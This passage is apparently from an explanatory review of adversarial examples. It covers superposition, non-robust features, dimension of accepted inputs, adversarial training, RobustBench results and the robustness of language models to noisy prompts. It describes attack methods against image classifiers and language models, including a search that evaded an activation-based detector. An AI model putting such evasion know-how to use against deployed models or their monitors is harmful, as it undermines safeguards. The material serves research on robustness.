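The stronger evidence comes from removing the overlap. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. They also varied the number of classes for two sizes of network and measured robust accuracy:

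| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Any added difficulty from having more classes doesn't explain these figures. The network kept 87.2% robust accuracy with 10 classes in 5 dimensions, but only 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions.

The study also offers an explanation of why attacks on one network transfer to another. Networks tend to store features that often occur together in directions that interfere little with each other. When the data had no such patterns, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the classes came in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern linked all the classes, separately trained networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and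 98% transferred. On this account, two networks need to share the statistics of their training data for attacks to transfer, whether the data are pictures, text or anything else.

Results on real image classifiers were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (image classifiers with the same basic design as most language models) on CIFAR-10's ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had only 2 dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted well how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Yet the 10-dimensional classifier was almost as easy to fool, with 13.8% accuracy under attack compared with 11.5% for the 2-dimensional one. Overlap between the final class directions therefore can't be the main reason the wider classifier fails. Interference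 between features in earlier layers could be responsible, but the experiment measured only the last layer.

The explanation of why attacks transfer also has a gap. When the team started from a classifier already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 came close to 100%, but the arrangement of the classes differed from run to run. If attacks transferred only because classifiers shared an arrangement in this layer, they should transfer poorly between these classifiers, but the study gives no transfer rates for them.

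### How much superposition explains

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that it is enough to cause them, but that other causes exist. Older results support the more cautious view. Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s failed under attack even though it had no hidden layer in which features could overlap. The networks in Frei and colleagues' theorem are also fragile, even though they are not short of dimensions.

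In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in some cases and increases it in others. If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated a number of "effective features" from how evenly activity is spread over the autoencoder's units. Four equally active units count as four effective features, but if one of the four accounts for nearly all the activity, they count as little more than one. On tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased this number, at most doubling it. On tasks with ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. The number tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to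 fourfold in the deep layers.

This appears to contradict Gorton and Lewis, who saw signs of less superposition in the same type of network. Both results could be correct. Gorton and Lewis's classifiers had to tell apart the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Bereska and colleagues expect a network to lose features when the task is hard for its size. The two teams also measured different things, and neither counted overlapping features directly. Bereska and colleagues say their measure is useful only for comparisons. A network could also store more features and still become more robust if it arranged them better, as the exception for opposite pairs suggests. But if the measure is sound, a more robust network does not always have less superposition. Shi and colleagues reviewed all of these studies in September 2026 and judged that controlled examples do link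 overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody has established how common or how necessary this mechanism is in deep networks.

### What this predicts for language models

Language models almost certainly use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 8B represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers and chooses the next token from more than 128,000, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles. Bereska and colleagues estimated that an early layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, has more than 5,000 effective features in about 500 dimensions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that deliberately changing one feature inside a language model also affected overlapping features, and that the change worked more reliably when there was less interference. The study leaves open whether less overlap would also make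 a model harder to attack.

The toy models learned from random numbers, so interference can arise without text or an Assistant persona. If it matters in large networks, it should affect base models and assistants as well as image classifiers. But none of these experiments attacked a language model, and Stevinson and colleagues call it a conjecture that their findings extend to the largest models.

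One reason for caution is that someone typing a prompt can't adjust features individually, as the attacker in the worked example could when raising each of 99 features by 0.1. Each token activates many features at once, at strengths fixed by training. A long string combines many tokens, so a search might still find one in which the overlaps add up on a chosen feature, and people would probably see that string as gibberish. The soil prompt doesn't need this explanation, because its words are readable. Stronger evidence would come from showing that a garbled prompt with no related words activates the features behind its output only through their overlap with unrelated ones.

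## Experiments on image classifiers

If superposition causes adversarial examples, a perturbation is meaningless noise that exploits accidental overlaps between features inside the network. Alternatively, the perturbation may contain real evidence for the wrong class that people can't see. Better training might remove the overlaps, but training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using evidence that makes it more accurate.

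### Evidence that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the evidence is real. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. In other words, the number tends to have the same sign as the label. The feature is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

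E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose that photographs of cats and dogs differ by a faint fixed pattern. Each of a photograph's 3,072 values is shifted by 0.01, in one direction for cats and the opposite direction for dogs, while ordinary variation moves each value by about 0.1. Nobody would see the pattern, but a network that adds up all the values with the right signs gets about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs, with a random variation of only about 5.5, so it almost never makes a mistake. An attacker can turn a cat's +31 into a dog's −31 by moving each value 0.02 in the dog direction, which is about 5 steps out of 255.

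To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture they picked a target class and searched for a small perturbation that made the network choose it. The perturbation could have a length of at most 0.5, less than a third of what the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows.
3. They relabelled each perturbed picture with its target class.
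4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

One version used a random target. The other always used the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer was labeled "dog". All the labels in the second version look wrong to a person. Both versions were also repeated on larger photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and turtles, with a limit of 3.

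| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative because everything visible in those training pictures points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible content would call a clean bird a "cat" and score close to zero. The new network made this kind of mistake on 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 photographs but was right on 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. It had never seen a picture of a cat labelled "cat", so it must have learned about cats from faint traces in perturbed birds. Those traces must also be present in real photographs of cats, or they would not have helped on the test.

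As a control, the team built the perturbations with a robust network, which they had trained on attacked pictures. Changes this small rarely alter a robust network's answer, so they should add little evidence for the target class. New networks trained on these pictures scored 25.2% in the random version. In the next-class version they scored 5.8%, and 65.5% of their answers followed the shifted labels, as one would expect if they had learned from what people can see in the pictures.

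The team also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each labelled photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the labelled one. They then gave the adjusted picture that label. Any pattern that the robust network ignores still comes from the random starting photograph, so it doesn't predict the label. Ordinary training on these pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on clean photographs and 21.9% robust accuracy, while ordinary training on the original photographs gave zero robust accuracy. Training on attacked pictures still gave much higher robust accuracy, at 70.9%.

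In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), a set of replies to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out that this rules out any claim that a given design or training method makes networks fragile regardless of the data. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) goes further, suggesting that people may miss these patterns because their perception is less acute. If so, an input that means nothing to people may reveal a limit of human vision rather than a fault in the network.

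### How the new networks learned

Several researchers accepted the accuracies but explained them differently. One explanation was that pushing a picture toward "dog" might add a very faint but ordinary dog shape. When the targets are random, the original content no longer predicts the label, so even a trace of a dog shape could teach the new network something. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten robust features taken from a simple linear classifier. A linear model trained on only these features in the random version scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible shapes explain part of the 63.3%. In the next-class version, the same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy there.

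*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images that have not been perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, ran it on the 50,000 training photographs and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with its wrong labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothes. A new network trained only on those pictures and labels classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly.

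Wallace's explanation is distillation, meaning that a trained network's answers, even wrong ones, pass on what it has learned. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, because a network can only pass on useful patterns if it has them. They suggest that Wallace's first network might have called a horse on a green background a "frog", which would teach the new network that frogs appear on green. But people can see a green background, so Wallace's experiment doesn't show that networks use patterns people can't see. The next-class version of the original experiment is better evidence that they do, because its backgrounds mislead the new network as much as its animals do.

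Nakkiran (2019) made a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by building perturbations that carry no useful evidence. Nakkiran trained ten other networks on the same photographs, from different random starting weights, then searched for perturbations that made the target network give the wrong answer while the other ten gave the right one. With perturbations limited to a straight-line distance of 2.5, these attacks worked on the target network 99.3% of the time. Only 1.7% of them worked on a newly trained network, compared with 82.5% of ordinary attacks.

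Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation:

| Perturbations | Limit | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Straight-line distance of 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | Straight-line distance of 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary | 8 steps out of 255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 8 steps out of 255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

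With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new networks learned the visible content and almost nothing else. This also answers part of Wallace's argument, since the first network agreed with the label on every one of these pictures, yet the new networks learned nothing useful about the true classes from them. The third row shows that the original result depends on the attack. Under the per-value limit, even with ordinary perturbations, the new network learned less from them than from the visible content, although 23.7% is still well above guessing.

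Nakkiran also devised a task in which every picture is all black or all white, apart from a little noise. A cut-off at mid-grey would solve it and resist any change of less than 0.9 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained with 10% of the labels wrong was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, however, a change of 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture. In this task the fragility came from memorising wrong labels, and the pictures contained no hidden pattern to exploit.

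Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing errors in networks would therefore not be enough to eliminate them. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their view. Nakkiran's attacks do not fool other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect of attacks that exploit one network's quirks.

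### Features that depend on how a network learned

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the hidden patterns are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They used data designed so that only the features of an ordinary classifier would predict the labels. They trained networks on it with labels and with three methods that do not use labels:

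- matching up altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning)
- filling in hidden patches
- removing added noise

They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and tested it on ordinary photographs. To compare the methods fairly, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when it learned from the original photographs.

Non-robust features worked well for networks trained with labels, but their ratio fell to 0.307 in the worst of the four methods. Robust features kept a ratio of at least 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. In the reverse test, a contrastive network trained on perturbations made on another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.7%.

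Whether this makes the features "not real" depends partly on what counts as useful. A network trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that only helps predict labels. Its failure to use the pattern therefore doesn't contradict the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that the pattern predicts labels on ordinary photographs. The results do show that the inputs a network responds to depend on what it was trained to do. If this also holds outside vision, a network trained to predict text would have its own set of strange inputs, even if it shares the underlying weakness with image classifiers.

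Li and colleagues also weakened the claim that cleaning the data makes networks robust. They tested networks with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and let each pixel value change by at most 4 steps out of 255, half the usual limit. Networks trained with labels on the supposedly robust pictures classified about 12% of images correctly under attack, and networks trained with one method that doesn't use labels classified only 0.2% correctly. Removing non-robust features from the data therefore seems to help a little in some cases, but most of the weakness remains.

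Despite these replies, the next-class experiment still supports the narrower claim that standard attacks on classifiers trained with labels work partly by adding patterns that do predict the wrong class in ordinary photographs. Nobody has a good explanation of the 43.7% result that doesn't involve such patterns. But networks can also be fragile without them, as the black and white squares show, and no experiment has measured how much each cause contributes in an ordinary classifier. The patterns are sometimes visible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged the perturbations from 270 networks and found shapes that people could usually name.

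### How many pictures a network accepts

The relabelling experiments are about small changes to photographs, so they don't explain fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues found such images by evolutionary search, which keeps the images that score highest, alters them at random and repeats. Their work doesn't show whether these images are rare or make up most possible images.

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure this in March 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

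{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

This is the set of all pictures x, each made of D values between 0 and 1, for which the network gives class c a probability above 90%. To sample it, they repeated the earlier search from random static up to a million times and kept the first picture in each search to pass 90%. They then estimated the dimension of these samples, roughly the number of independent ways the samples vary.

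One of their measures is the participation ratio. They find the main directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ along each, and compute

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144 / 102, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variation.

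The other measure compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The more similar the two distances are, the higher the estimated dimension. On a surface with d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ^(−d). The chance that it is more than twice as far away is therefore one in four in two dimensions and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. With limited samples, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its results are lower bounds.

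| Network | Values per picture | Participation ratio of accepted pictures | Participation ratio of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | About 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, large pictures | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The neighbour method gave a dimension of at least 500 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They conclude that a network classifies as cats exponentially many pictures that no person would call cats.

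CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with captions, so it has no fixed list of classes. The researchers counted a picture as accepted if its similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. They tried captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" as well as the string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of pictures CLIP accepted for the gibberish caption had as high a dimension as the sets for real captions, and the pictures looked like noise in both cases. The high dimensions therefore don't reflect anything about bedrooms or cats. The results also suggest that the weakness isn't limited to classifiers trained on fixed labels.

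A photograph usually scores only about 0.3 against a vague caption, and static scores about 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6, the images CLIP accepts as cats therefore exclude ordinary photographs of cats and include only pictures that score higher against the caption than any normal photograph does.

### What the dimension does and doesn't measure

A set of pictures can have a high dimension but a small volume. Suppose a network accepted a picture only if 12 particular values were within 1% of their maximum, whatever the other 3,060 were. The participation ratio would be about 3,060, the same as for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but the accepted pictures would fill only 1 part in 10^24 of the space. A random picture would still be only about 2 units from the nearest accepted one, whereas two random pictures are typically 22.6 units apart. An attacker benefits from this closeness, so the argument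 about adversarial examples can work even if the claim about volume is wrong.

The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the figure for the network covers every picture the search could find, while the figure for people covers only photographs in a dataset. People would still recognise a cat in a drawing or in a photograph covered with faint noise, so the set of pictures they accept as cats must vary in many more than 10 or 20 ways, although it surely doesn't include random static.

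Every search starts from random static, which varies equally in all directions. By the same formula, a million pictures of untouched static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the figures for the two ordinary classifiers. Their searches passed the threshold after moving only a very short distance, so the samples were still nearly the static they started from, and the measured dimension mostly describes the starting points.

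Salvatore and colleagues also sampled robust networks starting from static and found participation ratios as low as about 250, so starting from static doesn't always produce a high ratio. But those searches ended far from where they began, which would have erased most of the static. In another check, they started from photographs of other classes and searched for pictures that a network would accept as trucks. They report only the distances for these searches, which were slightly shorter than those from static and followed the same pattern across networks. If they had measured the dimension of these samples for an ordinary classifier, it would probably have been low, since photographs of dogs with tiny changes still vary much as the original photographs do.

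The figure of 3,060 dimensions is therefore hard to interpret by itself. The short distances are more informative because they don't depend on starting from static. A small change to almost any picture, whether static or a photograph, can make an ordinary network classify it as a truck with high confidence. This also means that fooling images are extremely common, since there is one near almost every picture of static.

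### Distance and robustness

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues worked out a simplified case. They replaced the accepted pictures with a solid ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that has d dimensions and a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d) / 6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of these, the picture and the centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend, and is zero if it reaches far enough.

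With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509, nearly the same as the squared distance between two random pictures. In simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, still four times what the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows. The simplified case therefore explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but not why real networks fail after such small changes.

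The theory predicts that more robust networks should accept lower-dimensional sets of inputs. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. Their plots show a clear negative correlation, but they report no coefficient. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from static rose from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

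In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples still looked like noise, and their participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 depending on the class. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratios were 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and some samples of these classes looked like the animals. Even so, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' samples matched those in real photographs barely better than chance.

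Salvatore and colleagues use this to argue that non-robust features are not the whole explanation. If robust networks had only learned to ignore certain patterns, they say, the set of pictures the networks accept would not have shrunk so much. Their argument doesn't rule out the earlier account, because a network that ignores thousands of faint patterns might well accept far fewer kinds of static.

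It is also unclear whether lower dimension makes a network robust or is a by-product of robustness, because none of the networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. Confidence may account for part of the trend. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. The 90% threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, which would by itself push the search further from static and could make the samples less varied. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence would help to separate the effect of confidence from that of robustness.

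Salvatore and colleagues think language models have the same problem. They conjecture that for any next token there are probably exponentially many gibberish strings that make it likely, but they measured no language model. A very large number would not be surprising, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens. Even if only one in 10^50 worked, there would be 10^52 working prompts. The more important result for images was that a picture the classifier accepts lies close to almost any starting point. Testing this on text would require a measure of distance between strings, such as the number of tokens an attacker has to replace.

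### Large changes that keep the label

The soil prompt pointed to the opposite failure, in which nearly everything in the input changes and the answer stays the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, produced this failure in image classifiers in July 2026. Borji's search keeps the label and requires the change to be large:

distance(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

Here x is a photograph with the correct label y, x′ is the changed picture, and f(x′) is the network's answer. Each step moves x′ in the direction that makes the network more confident in y. If x′ is still too close to x, the procedure then moves it to the minimum distance.

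Borji altered pictures from CIFAR-10 until they were 16 units from the originals, more than nine times the usual limit for attacks. The network still gave the correct label every time, with nearly 100% confidence. To estimate how much recognisable content was left, Borji tested a second network with a different design on the altered pictures. Its accuracy fell from 93% on the originals to 48.5%. In a pilot study with five people, recognition fell much further.

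Random noise of the same total size reduced the second network's accuracy to 14.5%. The pictures made by search therefore still contained information that another network could use to recognise the object, even when people could no longer see the object. This fits the idea that networks share patterns people miss. The agreement largely disappeared on bigger photographs from ImageNet, where a second network recognised only about 10% of the pictures, and none after the largest changes. On those photographs, the first network was probably responding to something specific to itself.

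A small vision transformer also kept giving the changed pictures the same labels. Its pictures were even more specific to it, and the other networks recognised only 12% to 14% of them after the largest changes. None of these networks had learned from text, so a language model giving the same answer to a garbled prompt does not alone show a weakness that comes from learning language.

Detectors that look for low confidence flagged none of the CIFAR-10 pictures. A detector that compared the activity in ResNet-18's last hidden layer with its usual activity flagged all of them. But when the attacker's search also tried to keep that activity normal, the detector flagged none, and at least 99% of the attacks still worked.

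Borji also found that training on attacked pictures made no difference to how often the new attack succeeded. A network with 45% robust accuracy was fooled as reliably as an undefended one, and across all the defences the correlation between robust accuracy and resistance to the new attack was about −0.02. That correlation is not very informative, because the attack succeeded almost every time against every defence, so resistance hardly varied.

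The result can be consistent with the 18-network study, in which more robust networks accepted fewer kinds of static. The 43% network in that study also accepted pictures that looked like noise, and recognisable samples appeared only in networks with robust accuracies of 60% or more. Borji didn't test any network that robust, so the test doesn't show whether the most robust classifiers would also keep their labels on unrecognisable pictures.

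## Training against attack and larger models

If networks are fragile because of how engineers train them, different training should make them less fragile. The main attempt is adversarial training, in which engineers attack a network during training and teach it to give the right answers anyway. Most of the robust classifiers in the earlier experiments were trained this way.

### An attack inside every training step

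Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small after the worst permitted change to each picture:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ stands for the weights of the network f, x is a picture with the correct label y, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The perturbation δ can be any change within a set limit, such as 8 steps out of 255 for each pixel value. For each batch of pictures, the inner step searches for the δ that raises the loss most, and the outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. The next batch needs a new search because the network has changed.

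For a linear classifier, the perturbation from Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument is the exact answer to the inner search. Feng and Paudice (2026) use it in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*. Suppose one input is 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, while a hundred fainter inputs are each 0.02 or −0.02. With a weight of 1 on every input, the faint ones add 2 to the correct answer, four times as much as the strong one. If an attacker can change each input by 0.03, the strong input still adds 0.47, but the faint ones add 100 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −1, which favours the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore reduces the classifier's reliance on the faint inputs, even if they help on ordinary data. As a result, a robust network may be less accurate on ordinary pictures.

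Adversarial training with the usual ten-step search also takes nine times as much computation per training step, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It may need more training steps as well. Feng and Paudice proved that for any number of steps, there is a dataset on which a linear classifier's loss is still above its minimum by an amount that depends only on the attack limit. The proof uses the worst data for each number of steps and may not apply to deep image classifiers. But as with the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, a robust solution exists and training takes a very long time to approach it.

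### From 0% to 74%

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and also takes in results from stronger attacks. These are the figures for the networks that anyone can download from it:

| Pictures | Attack limit | Ordinary network: clean accuracy | Ordinary network: robust accuracy | Most robust network: clean accuracy | Most robust network: robust accuracy |
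|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps out of 255 per value | 94.78% | 0.00% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance of 0.5 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps out of 255 per value | 76.52% | 0.00% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Under the per-value limit on CIFAR-10, the best result rose from 59.53% for a 2019 network to 65.87% in 2020, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a higher ImageNet figure, 71% robust accuracy at the same limit. That result is from a 2024 network with about a billion weights, trained on about 5 billion examples.

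The most robust networks in the table are larger than the ordinary ones, so the table understates the accuracy lost by making a network robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same design. On average, the robust ones lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under the per-value limits, but only 4.0 points under the straight-line limit, which is a weaker threat. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they lost 14 points. These averages include networks going back to 2018, and newer ones tend to lose less.

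In RobustBench, a network design called WideResNet-28-10 has 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training with many synthetic pictures added to the data, the same design reaches 67.31%, while its clean accuracy falls from 94.78% to 92.44%. The number of inputs and the layers are the same in both cases, so neither high-dimensional input nor this kind of network forces a classifier to fail on every attacked picture. Most of the failure at this limit comes from how engineers usually train the network. Failures on the remaining third of attacked pictures could still be unavoidable, or they could come from training methods that still need improvement.

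### A predicted ceiling, and some bad test pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out in 2024 whether bigger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained classifiers with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic pictures it becomes

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

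where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula showed that earlier teams had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to choose better sizes and trained the network that holds the CIFAR-10 record in the table. Training it took over 10^21 arithmetic operations. By their estimate, matching people would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. The estimate extrapolates very far from one family of networks and one training recipe, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

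They also asked why the ceiling should be 90% and not 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can classify images, labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled the record network. The people were right only about 64% of the time. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly or one person did so with high confidence, and 727 pictures failed this test. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of the wrong class. If people labelled every attacked picture that did not fool the network correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

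Some of those human errors had nothing to do with the attack. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and the same people seem to have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore explain part of the shortfall from 100%, but the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points. The comparison also favours people, because the attack was aimed at the network and not at them.

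Attacks on ordinary networks look like noise to people, but some attacks on this robust network produced invalid pictures, which people misread in the same way as the network. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar effect at a lecture, where the audience chose from a short list of classes and agreed with a network's wrong answers. The lecture demonstration is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

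RobustBench still ranks the 2024 network first. When Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. Bunzel lists a modified version of the same network at 75.28%, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, perhaps because a stronger attack has since lowered the figure.

### Changes that the training did not include

Zaremba and colleagues point out a more basic limit of adversarial training. Engineers have to know in advance which changes an attacker may make, because the inner search covers only those changes. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three networks trained against small perturbations correctly classified only 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, and adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of damage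 in that test set.

The same is true of visible changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs and trained a classifier to ignore them. The trained classifier could then handle patterns of other shapes, but not patterns in new colours. Six people who classified pictures with such patterns stayed above 93% accuracy even when the patterns were strong.

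Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 image models on a range of visible changes, such as pasted objects, blur and artistic styles. On average, a model ten times as large was fooled about 13 percentage points less often, while ten times as much training data reduced the rate by about 3 points. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger models also tended to have more training data. Scale seems to help much more with visible changes like these than with perturbations made by search. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that takes both pictures and text. Its accuracy fell from 57.0% on clean photographs to 13.0% on attacked copies, even though the attacker had built the perturbations against other models.

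A network can therefore resist small perturbations without seeing as people do. Salvatore and colleagues found that the most robust classifiers accept fewer kinds of static. But even a robust network need not sort pictures into human categories, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) indicates.

### Language models and meaningless text

Language models also make more mistakes when their input contains random errors, and neither size nor accuracy reliably predicts how many more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on working out what a user wants. Among the 28 that did reasonably well, swapping adjacent words lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on average, and removing capital letters didn't lower it at all. Typos lowered it more, by amounts that varied widely between models.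 Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean text, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they did for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size.

In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to prompts reduced accuracy by 6.9% for GPT-5-nano, 22.3% for a Gemini model and 35.7% for the small Gemma-2-2B, all relative to each model's usual accuracy. The even smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B lost only 10%.

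Heavy noise can make a capable model fail. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that Qwen3-30B, answering without written reasoning, solved 94.1% of a set of school maths problems. It solved 48.2% when typos were added, and 1.1% at the heaviest level of noise. But people probably couldn't read the worst of these problems either, so the 1.1% figure doesn't show a difference between people and models.

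A closer parallel to the altered panda is text that looks the same to people but reaches the model as different tokens. A model normally reads a common word as one token, but a program can split the word into unusual pieces. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, found that random splits reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion weights by 29.8%. Training on randomly split text made models more resistant to both random and adversarial changes without making them less accurate on normal text. Only models that read tokens have this weakness, but the remedy is much the same as for images.

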